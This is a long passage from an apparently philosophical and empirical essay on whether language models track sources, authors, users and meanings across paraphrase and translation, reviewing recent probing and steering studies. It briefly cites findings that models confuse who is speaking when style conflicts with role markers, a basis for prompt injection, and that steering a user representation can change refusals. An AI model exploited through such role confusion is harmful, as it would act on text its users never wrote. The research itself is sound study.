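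Unlike a lamp, the author of a text also has motives. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) notes that research on how people guard against bad information separates a source's competence from its motivations. A flatterer, for example, may know that the food he praises is terrible. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), recent research suggests that a Bayesian model that accounts for an adviser's mental states best describes how people decide how far to follow advice.

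Whether a language model makes such inferences is an empirical question. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple artificial sources can act as though it were using Bayes' rule to infer which source it is reading. But the proof depends on specific assumptions about the sources and doesn't establish that models do this with ordinary prompts.

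### Whether models weigh sources by reliability

To measure the effect of a source, researchers need to hold the plausibility of the claim fixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this by using conflicting facts that are equally plausible. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) instead swapped the track records of two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked 13 models which source had the better record and, separately, which claim the evidence supported. The table gives results for six of the models on the most tightly controlled scenarios.

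| Model | Correctly named the source with the better record | Change in the model's choice after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

If there are only two possible answers and we take the records at face value, the source with 4 out of 8 is no better than a coin toss. The other source's claim is then right with probability 7/8, and a reader with no other evidence should always prefer it. GPT-6 Sol did, while Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record but didn't use that information. This failure may not be permanent. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for an earlier model, Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the swap rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. It reached 64.4 when they arranged the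 facts by source and gave the model a rule for weighing them.

Models have done worse when they had to remember from training how reliable a source was. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different number. In nearly 670,000 trials, the size of a model's revision correlated at 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the researchers had models rate each outlet first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an independent measure of reliability, but the revisions correlated at only 0.46 with the models' own ratings. So the models misjudged some sources and didn't make full use of their own judgments.

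The newest model in that study was GPT-5, so the result may not hold for current models. Two studies of older models had similar results. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model consistently put trustworthy sources first, although models that reason before answering did better. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that models did not consistently follow Bayesian norms when evidence varied in how informative and reliable it was.

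In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether a source's record on one subject affects how much models trust it on others. Six models read about two villagers who had forecast a river's level for twenty weeks, one correctly 18 times and the other 10 times. Every model gave more credence to the better forecaster's new forecasts, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Five also trusted that villager more about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly more when the villager said that spirits had caused it. In four of those five, this difference between natural causes and spirits remained when the prompt described a village where people take spirits to exist.

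These models tracked one person's record across several subjects, but they didn't assume that someone reliable on one subject is reliable on all of them. That is often sensible, since being good at forecasting rivers is weak evidence of knowing about spirits. Someone testing for constancy therefore has to decide in advance how far an author's reliability should extend.

### Correlations of style

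A skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that models track authors. On this view, a model learns which features of wording go with which names and kinds of claim, and the person who wrote the text plays no part in explaining the model's success.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives some support to the skeptic. It uses Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge infers a distal fact from imperfect cues and can fail because the cues are poor or because the judge uses them badly. Laubrock gave six small open models and their post-trained versions German texts written by people and by AI. Probes on the models' activations distinguished the human texts from the AI texts well, but classifiers that only counted words did as well or better. On short chat messages, the word-count classifiers reached a sensitivity of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes,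 where 0 is chance.

The probes also failed to transfer between genres. With both Gemma and Qwen, a probe that Laubrock trained on newspaper text tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI chat messages. Some features that mark AI writing in a newspaper seem to mark human writing in a chat. This is the opposite of constancy, because the response reversed when the genre changed, even though the kind of author stayed the same.

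Laubrock's result is limited to models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to the question of whether the author was a person or an AI. Fable 5.2 and other leading models made the same distinction with high accuracy across many kinds of text. A model could also rely on cues of style and still track an author, since vision relies on imperfect cues too. The skeptic needs to show that the model's response follows the style when the style doesn't match the author.

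The restaurant example suggests a way to test this. The model's context would include reviews by two people who write in the same gushing style. One praised three bad restaurants, and the other criticized them. The model then reads an unsigned hotel review in the same style that contains clues to which of them wrote it, such as a mention of a difficult aunt who also appears in one reviewer's earlier reviews. If the model discounts the praise only when the clues point to the reviewer who praised the bad restaurants, the effect can't come from the style alone. Desai and colleagues tested whether models recognize authors, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether models use a source's record, but this experiment would require a model to do both.

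## The conversation partner as the distal object

The tenant who pastes a landlord's letter into a chat is also an author, because the tenant wrote the question below it. But the author of a training document finished it before the model learned from it, and nothing the model writes can affect that document. A conversation partner reads the model's replies during the exchange and can correct them. If the model asks whether a light on the boiler is flashing, the tenant can go and look, and the next tokens in the context depend partly on the model's question.

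This loop helps a model in some of the ways that movement helps an animal. Someone who is unsure of an object's shape can walk around it and see how its appearance changes. Similarly, a model can ask a question in two ways, or suggest an explanation and see whether the tenant accepts it. It can't do this during pre-training, because its predictions don't change the next token in a document. Even with the loop, a model might answer each message well without keeping track of who sent it.

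### Reading and changing what a model infers about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had two language models write conversations in which the user had a certain age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To each conversation they added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained probes on the activations at the last token. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

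The researchers used a second set of probes, which read the end of the user's message, to find directions for changing the model's activations. They steered the model toward opposite values of an attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the model's original answer included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered the model toward low user status, its answer stated that there were no direct flights.

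The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the same conversations, without a language model.

| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probes | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Garg calls the wording score a floor and the best possible score a ceiling, and scores a probe as (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor). For gender, with a ceiling of 100%, that is (94 − 92) ÷ (100 − 92), or about a quarter. Because the floor and ceiling are only 8 points apart, a difference of a point or two changes the result a lot. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues were specific to the model playing the user. Strictly speaking,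 these conversations had no user to track. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

The interventions are separate evidence, because they show that something in the activations affects the answers. But a direction for "the kind of text teenagers write" could also affect them. Chen and colleagues' trial with 19 real people gives a little evidence that the model represents the person rather than just the kind of text. After six turns, the probes matched what people reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the probe showed that the model represented him as a woman, which was incorrect but consistent with the suggestions.

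*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Transluce, centers on the difference between a user's actual traits and a model's *revealed belief* about them, defined as what the model's later answers take for granted. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that answers in euros has revealed a belief about where the user is from. The researchers trained a second language model, a decoder, to answer questions about the first one's activations. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B on real conversations that people had held with other chatbots. The decoder's answers matched the person's actual gender 61% of the time and Llama's revealed belief about it 73% of the time.

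Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether one compact state carries a model's beliefs about its user. They compressed the model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers and passed these to a copy of the model that never saw the conversation. They trained the compression so that the copy would answer questions about the user as the original did. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting these numbers changed the targeted belief 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the full activations and 13% for a random shift. The targeted shifts also changed 37% of answers about other attributes, so the state doesn't fully separate the user's traits. Changing the user's inferred intent could also change whether a model refused the same request.

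Holmov and colleagues point out that their purpose depends on who the model believes the user is, and that belief may be false. A false belief about the tenant can still be about the tenant, just as someone who sees a gray surface as white still sees that surface. But the state's agreement with the model's own answers can't show that it tracks a person. Showing that requires the state to respond correctly when the conversation changes.

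### Stability and updating in a long conversation

If a model has something like constancy for its partner, its representation of that partner should persist when the topic changes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with 14,000 scripted conversations. In some, the user stated a gender, age group, race or economic status and then talked for six rounds about neutral topics such as bread or watching movies. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B still identified the stated group over 90% of the time, but probes on OLMo 2 7B identified age only 67% of the time.

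Topics that people associate with a group other than the user's had a larger effect. In conversations like one where a man introduces himself as a man and then talks about designing clothes, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For several groups, the probe on Gemma 2 9B favored the stereotype over what the user had said. The topic acts like colored light that the visual system fails to discount. Interests are some evidence of a person's group when the person hasn't stated it, but they should count for very little when the person has.

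The wording of users' messages also affects how well a probe works. Holmov and colleagues trained one probe on messages in which users stated their attributes outright. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 or 0.99 on those messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attributes. A probe trained on natural conversations carried over better. In Llama it scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on outright statements, and in Qwen3 it scored 0.72 and 0.58. The models therefore seem to represent stated and inferred attributes in only partly the same way.

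A representation of the partner also has to change when the partner does. For example, a user might ask for a table for four and later make it six. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied such changes in eight models. The old value remained readable at the place where the user first gave it, with 87% to 90% accuracy, and the new value was about as readable at its own place. But just before the model acted, a probe for which value was current scored between 48% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

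After the user replaced a value, hiding the old one from the model still affected its choice, though less than half as strongly as when that value was current. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one. The larger models did better. When a final cue determined which value applied, and a model had to choose correctly in both versions of a dialogue, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 2.7% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 72.1%. So the models retain what the partner said but have difficulty identifying which statements still hold.

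Not every contrary sign should change the record. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory program that has labeled a user a "social enthusiast". The program keeps the label after the user skips one invitation, which a busy week could explain, but revises it once several later sessions suggest that the user prefers solitude. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that the user is sociable, and a solitary person is twice as likely as a sociable one to skip a gathering. One skip lowers the odds to 10 to 1. Five independent skips lower them to 20 to 32, so the user is now more likely to be solitary.

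Probes may also become misleading as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated true from false answers. After some role-playing conversations, it reversed true and false for questions about the topic under discussion, though it still worked for general science questions. If the same thing happens to probes for user attributes, a probe's reading might change late in a chat because the model encodes the user differently, even if what it infers about the user has stayed the same.

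### Pasted letters, shared accounts and automated partners

In the tenant's message, the landlord is the distal cause of the letter's wording, but the tenant is the conversation partner. The word "I" refers to the landlord in the letter and to the tenant below it. A signature, a greeting or a line such as "my landlord sent me this" can mark the boundary between the two. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a user-profiling prompt with instructions to use first-person statements and exclude quoted content. These instructions conflict if the tenant pastes the letter without quotation marks, because the letter is full of the landlord's first-person statements. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models' internal representation of who is speaking follows style when style conflicts with formal role markers.

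A good test would keep the letter the same and change only the line above it. "My landlord sent me this" makes the user the tenant, while "I'm about to send this to my tenant" makes the user the landlord. A model that tracks its partner should assign the user a different role in each case, but a model that relies on the bulk of the wording should not, because almost all the tokens are identical.

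Two people on one account are harder to tell apart. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes owners who let family or friends use their account, employees who use a company's account, and people who split the cost with near strangers. The partner is whoever is typing now, and the text may contain no sign that someone else has taken over. A stored name can even be the wrong person's. As of June 2024, 15% of ChatGPT users had their first names stored, according to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025). A change in spelling habits might reveal the second person. So might messages that seem unlikely to come from one person, such as one about retirement followed by one about tomorrow's school exam. But one person could have written both, the second on behalf of a grandchild.

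A model that holds a steady profile of its user through contrary messages will take longer to notice a second person. The benchmark *BeliefShift* (2026), which follows changing beliefs across sessions, can't measure this delay because it has only one user per history. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), several users shared an agent in a 3D virtual environment, and the models relied strongly on which way a speaker was facing, even when the speaker meant to address someone else. A text-only model has no such cue and depends on names, labels and content.

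The partner may also be a program, such as a letting agency's chatbot. The chatbot is the partner in the exchange because it reads and answers the model's messages, although a promise to repair the boiler comes from the agency. Style is the main clue to which program it is. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models could identify some other models from their replies, especially those of their own family, and could adapt to them. But Desai and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed 93% and 99% of texts to OpenAI or Anthropic, often citing traits that other companies' models share, so their answers were stable because they barely depended on who had produced the text.

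The context also includes the model's own earlier output, whose distal cause is the model together with the sampling program. If the model mistook this output for the user's words, it would treat its own guesses as facts about the user. Role markers and style can both reveal the source. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model identified text as its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 when it had written the text and near zero when a human had. It also classified famous passages it had memorized as not its own, so predictability alone doesn't explain the result.

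*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model keeps internal features associated with the assistant when it plays an assigned role, but not when it writes characters in a story. This suggests that activations can distinguish speaking in a role from narrating a character. But a developer can insert text the model never produced into its turns. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script that another model had written, the activations changed much as they did in a genuine conversation.

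### Quine, Davidson and the common cause

The philosopher Donald Davidson instead held that a second person helps to determine which object a thought is about. James, in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, traces this idea to Davidson's long dispute with his mentor, W. V. O. Quine, over what causes a speaker to utter a sentence about the surroundings. Quine favored the stimulation of the speaker's sensory receptors, while Davidson favored the objects themselves. Vilardo (2025), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, examines Davidson's claim that both positions appear in Quine's own *Word and Object*.

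Davidson objected that Quine's view leads to skepticism. Suppose a speaker gets from warthogs exactly the stimulation we get from rabbits, and says "Gavagai" whenever a warthog trots past. If meaning depends on stimulation, we should translate the word as "rabbit", which makes the speaker wrong every time, and we can't rule out that we are wrong in the same way. The speaker is right if meaning depends on the object, because the word then means "warthog". Language models raise a related difficulty for the proximal view, because two models with different tokenizers receive different numbers for the same letter about a broken boiler. If both have states about the boiler, matching stimulation can't explain why.

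Even if we count only distal causes, a response has many of them. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a statement in which Davidson appeals to at least two creatures that respond at the same time to "common distal stimuli" and to each other. Suppose a child says "cow" as a cow walks by, and a teacher sees the cow, hears the child and nods. The child's response has causes all along a line from the cow through the light to the child's eye, and the teacher's response has its own line. Each retinal pattern lies on only one line, and the two lines meet at the cow. Davidson called this *triangulation*.

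In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2018) defends triangulation as the second step of a longer argument. The first step is that the causes of simple utterances such as "There is a cow" help determine what those utterances mean. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* notes that philosophers usually distinguish two uses of triangulation, one to locate the relevant cause and the other concerning objectivity. On the second use, if a child says "cow" and the teacher doesn't agree, the mismatch gives the child a way to grasp that a response can be wrong.

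Critics deny that triangulation settles what a thought is about. When two creatures respond to a cow, the farmer who opened the gate is also a common cause of both responses, so their agreement rules out each one's private stimulation as the object but doesn't single out the cow. Another objection is that the argument shows at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must have done so.

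### Whether a text exchange supplies the common cause

When a tenant describes a boiler to a text-only model, the boiler affects the tenant's belief, the belief affects the message, and the message affects the model. The most recent cause shared by the tenant's next action and the model's next output is the tenant's belief. The conversation adds a second person, but the boiler still affects the model only through the tenant.

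The pasted letter is different, because the tenant can read it and the model receives it as tokens. If the model writes that an engineer is coming on Tuesday and the tenant replies that it's Thursday, both can check the letter. In a text-only conversation, the two therefore respond to a common cause most clearly when the object is a text, such as a letter, a contract or a piece of code.

A famous object is an intermediate case. A user may have seen the Eiffel Tower, and the model learned about it from other people who had seen it, so the causal lines from the user and the model meet at the tower without passing through the user's beliefs. But the model's line dates from training, and Davidson asked for simultaneous responses. The user can at least react to what the model writes now, which the people who wrote the training text can't do.

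A log from the boiler's control unit would supply the missing route. Suppose the model suggests opening a valve, the tenant opens it, the logged pressure rises from 0.4 to 1.3 bar, and the tenant reports that the radiators are warm. The boiler explains why the log and the report changed together. Even without a log, the tenant might write, "I opened the valve and nothing happened." If the tenant had expected it to work, that expectation doesn't explain the report, so the model has some evidence of a cause beyond the tenant's beliefs. A letter written before the conversation can't provide this evidence, because its writer wasn't responding to the model's advice.

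The conversation partner can also be the object where the two lines meet. The man who was offered dresses knows his gender independently of the chat, the model infers it from his messages, and he can object when the inference is wrong. To test whether the model tracks him, a researcher could have him correct it once, talk about other things for twenty turns, and then ask again what to wear.

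## Stability across paraphrase and translation

Twenty turns about other topics would change almost all the text in that conversation but not the man's gender. Rewording a single sentence is a smaller change to the input, and researchers have tested it far more often. Consider four sentences:

- "The bridge closed on Tuesday."
- "On Tuesday the bridge was shut to traffic."
- "Le pont a fermé mardi."
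- "The bridge closed on Thursday."

Suppose a model reads one of these sentences and a user asks when the bridge closed. If the model tracks what the sentence reports, its answer, and any internal state that carries the information, should be the same after the first three and different after the fourth. A system that went by wording would do the opposite, because the first and fourth sentences differ by one word, while the English and French sentences share no words.

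A model that always answered "Tuesday" would be stable across the first three sentences and fail only on the fourth. Even passing both halves of the test is weak evidence, since a program with a list of English and French weekdays could do it. Researchers therefore use many wordings and also look at activations.

The paraphrases also have to be good. Strictly, the second sentence leaves open whether people could still walk across the bridge. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword test questions and then filtered the results. One filter divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and kept only pairs that scored below 0.8. The first two bridge sentences share four words and the shorter has five, so they score exactly 0.8 and would fail. The Tuesday and Thursday sentences also score 0.8, so counting shared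 words doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a different report. The researchers therefore had one model judge whether the questions in each pair meant the same thing and another check that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed that the questions matched for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs.

### Consistent answers and right answers

The usual stability score is the share of pairs of phrasings that get the same answer. With n phrasings there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so four phrasings make six. If their answers are A, A, A and B, three pairs match and the score is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Answers of A, A, B and B would score 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

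This calculation does not use the right answer. If the bridge closed on Tuesday and a model says "Friday" every time, its score is 1. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". A simple program, included for comparison, always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, one of the better models of the time, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. Even among facts that BERT-large got wrong with every phrasing, its answers agreed for 48.1% of the pairs of phrasings.

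A model can also be consistently wrong because its training text repeats a mistake, or consistently unhelpful because it declines to answer. Faghih and colleagues found that models with very little knowledge of the answers can be either stable or unstable across phrasings. They removed the randomness from sampling and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives results for four of their 13 models on a set of hard factual questions. "Mixed grades" is the share of questions for which different phrasings got different grades.

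| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Mixed grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Llama was by far the most stable of the four, but on a subset of these questions it declined to answer 95% of the time. Qwen was almost never right, so most of its mixed grades must come from switching between a wrong answer and no answer. The grades also understate instability, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect".

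Rewording the questions barely changed GPT-4.1's average accuracy, although it affected the model's grade on nearly a third of them. Accuracy can stay the same if, for example, rewording loses seven right answers in a hundred and gains seven others. In the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

Consistency is still some evidence of correctness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the two across larger models. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested how well consistency distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Consistency under paraphrase had an average AUROC across 16 models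 of 0.841 on arithmetic word problems, but only 0.547 on high-school statistics.

They did somewhat better by putting an irrelevant sentence before the unchanged question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year. The stability of the model's answers then predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.823 on factual questions, compared with 0.773 for paraphrase. On statistics, the AUROC was still only 0.597.

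### Elementary questions and the newest models

Most models in those studies are well behind the current ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, the same five models would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row, 86% of the time.

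Some drop is inevitable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, and these are scattered among the families, it will get about 89% of families right (0.97⁴). The actual figure is close to 89%, so these models' failures are mostly concentrated in particular questions. For each of the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one question.

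Most of the errors also have little to do with wording, since 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture. On the 57 families that contain only text, the nine best models got all 16 answers right for 83% to 97% of families, compared with 64% to 89% for families with images. The first range is the relevant one for a text-only model, which could receive the text questions unchanged. That range probably understates reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

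The variants aren't pure paraphrases either, because they rename people, reorder clauses or change details in ways that keep the logic of the task but may change the right answer. They resemble the whole set of bridge sentences, including the one about Thursday. A model that gave the same answer to every question in such a family would fail.

Some models did fail in roughly that way. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the detail that the question had changed, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Its response was too stable, because it stayed the same when the meaning of the text changed.

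### Features that several languages share

A model that gives stable answers across wordings or languages might still process each one separately, so researchers compare its activations to check. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they measured how similar in direction the activations for each sentence and its translation were, then subtracted the average similarity for mismatched pairs. Activations were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

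Sentences about the same topic might look alike only because they use related words. A further experiment controlled for this. It paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal description of who sold what to whom. The researchers then swapped the two names in the description, so that it contained the same words but had Evelyn selling the cake. In most of the models, the sentence's activations were closer to those of the correct description than to those of the swapped one, although BLOOM, an older model, did little better than chance. This is a stricter version of the Thursday test because the meaning changes while the words stay the same.

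The researchers tested whether the models use the shared patterns by subtracting the activation for "Bad" from the activation for "Good" and adding the difference to Llama-3's activations while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. The continuations became more positive. Reversing the difference made them more negative, and the English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

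*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, examined in more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognizable, such as a request for an opposite. Of the 27 features in the parts of the mechanism they had labeled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in each language's simplified diagram of the model's processing.

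The researchers then replaced some features with others:

| What they replaced | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| The features for "opposite", with those for "synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| The features for "small", with those for "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| The features for the language of the prompt | The same answer in another language |

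The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The model therefore keeps the content of a request partly separate from its language, much as a viewer can separate a surface's color from the lighting. The separation isn't perfect. The "synonym" features had to be amplified to about four times their normal strength to work, and the features for "large" affected the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one.

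A single pair of opposites may not be typical. The same researchers also compared whole paragraphs with their translations, measuring overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If 100 features are active in English and 100 in French, and 40 of them are the same, the overlap is 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

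Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later reported that the overlap increases with the length of the text. When they compared English and French versions of a paragraph, the last sentences tended to overlap more than the first. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences tended to overlap less, so the increase isn't just an accumulation of stray features. This preliminary result suggests that context helps a model determine what a text means, as it helps a visual system determine a color.

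*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared processing for equivalent questions, and changed the language of the output by editing a small set of features in the final layers. But shared processing doesn't guarantee the same answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues start *Bridging the Language Gap* from the fact that a model can answer a multi-step question in English and fail the same question in another language. A model may recover what the text says and still do worse with it, as it may when the text is split into tokens in an unusual way.

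### What a false sentence has in common with a true one

All these results concern what a text says, which can be false. If the bridge never closed, "On Tuesday the bridge was shut to traffic" is still just as good a paraphrase of "The bridge closed on Tuesday", and the French version is still an accurate translation. A model would presumably group the three sentences just as it would if they were true. The fourth sentence doesn't help distinguish what the text says from what happened, because replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" changes only the report.

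The stable item may therefore be *sentence meaning*, the content a sentence expresses whether or not it is true. On this view, the model tracks something beyond the tokens, but not the thing the sentence describes, such as a bridge. Similarly, someone who recognizes a portrait in both daylight and lamplight is tracking the painting, and can do so even if the painter invented the sitter.

This intermediate stage may have a counterpart in people. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) describe a network of human brain areas that responds to language but hardly at all to arithmetic, music or reasoning. Its activity is similar for a sentence and its paraphrases or translations. But it responds as strongly to Noam Chomsky's grammatical nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. They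 conclude that the network builds an abstract but shallow representation of meaning. They propose that deeper understanding depends on other areas, which construct a model of the situation and can also respond to sights and sounds.

If Casto and colleagues are right, a system can pass the paraphrase test before it has represented any situation. That doesn't tell us whether a language model goes on to represent one. They compare the language network with early text-only models such as GPT-2, and present their account of the other areas as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Even if the network responds equally strongly to sense and nonsense, it may represent them differently.

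### Probes for truth

A state that separated true sentences from false ones would reflect more than sentence meaning, since a false sentence is just as meaningful as a true one. Researchers have looked for such a state by training probes on a model's activations for true and false statements. These probes can be nearly perfect on statements like those they were trained on, but changes in wording have made them much less accurate.

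In the best-known early failure, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on positive statements could fall below chance on negated ones. A probe that only detected that "Paris" and "France" belong together would make this mistake, because it would accept "Paris is not in France" as well as "Paris is in France".

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined this problem layer by layer. Probes trained on simple positive statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both positive and negated statements. A plausible explanation is that early layers register which words go together and only later layers take the "not" into account. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*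 (2025) had already suggested that whether a probe generalizes to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

Negation changes what a sentence says, so these results are about the second half of the test. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested rewording more directly, in small open models trained to give wrong answers. It identified an "honesty direction" in their activations that had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

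New content may account for part of this apparently complete failure to survive rewording, because the paraphrased questions came from a held-out set. The detailed results support this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.587 when the researchers only replaced words, 0.593 when they restructured the sentences and 0.579 when they translated them into another language and back. If wording were the main problem, heavier rewording should have lowered the AUROC more.

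Other probe failures are also hard to interpret. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes often don't carry over from one task to another, which could mean that models have no general representation of truth. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail even when the truth is still readable from the same activations. If the model follows its instructions in every training example, the probe may learn to detect the answer the instructions call for, then fail when the instructions change, although a better-trained probe would have found the truth. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against particular probes than against the existence of a stable state.

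### One fact behind several meanings

The best reply to the objection is that representing the sentence's meaning may not be an alternative to representing the bridge. To understand "The bridge closed on Tuesday" is to represent a bridge as having closed on Tuesday. If the bridge stayed open, this representation of the bridge is inaccurate, just as a viewer can be wrong about the color of a surface. The fact that a false sentence can be paraphrased well then shows only that a stable representation can be inaccurate.

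This part of the reply assumes that the model's state has content that could be right or wrong about a bridge. A skeptic can say that the state only sorts sentences into groups that people would call synonymous. To answer that, we need cases where the meaning of the text changes but the model's response stays the same.

The arithmetic expressions "5+3" and "two plus six" aren't paraphrases, but they have the same total. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that a model's activations for such pairs were more alike than those for expressions with different totals, though this may be partly because expressions with the same total tend to contain numbers of similar size. An intervention provides stronger evidence. Given a prompt such as "4=1+", the model would normally write "3". When the researchers pushed its activations toward "2", it wrote "2+1", so the sum was still 4. At the best setting, this worked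 for more than 90% of 846 expressions. The model preserved the total when the expression changed, but a total isn't a distal cause.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for a physical object, the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responds to the bridge's name in various languages and to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", which differ in meaning from the name but refer to the same bridge, so it doesn't follow the meaning of any one sentence. It reaches its highest levels only for that bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into answers about unrelated things. But the feature would presumably also be active for a false sentence about the bridge, so it may show which object a text is about without showing that the model keeps track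 of the facts about that object.

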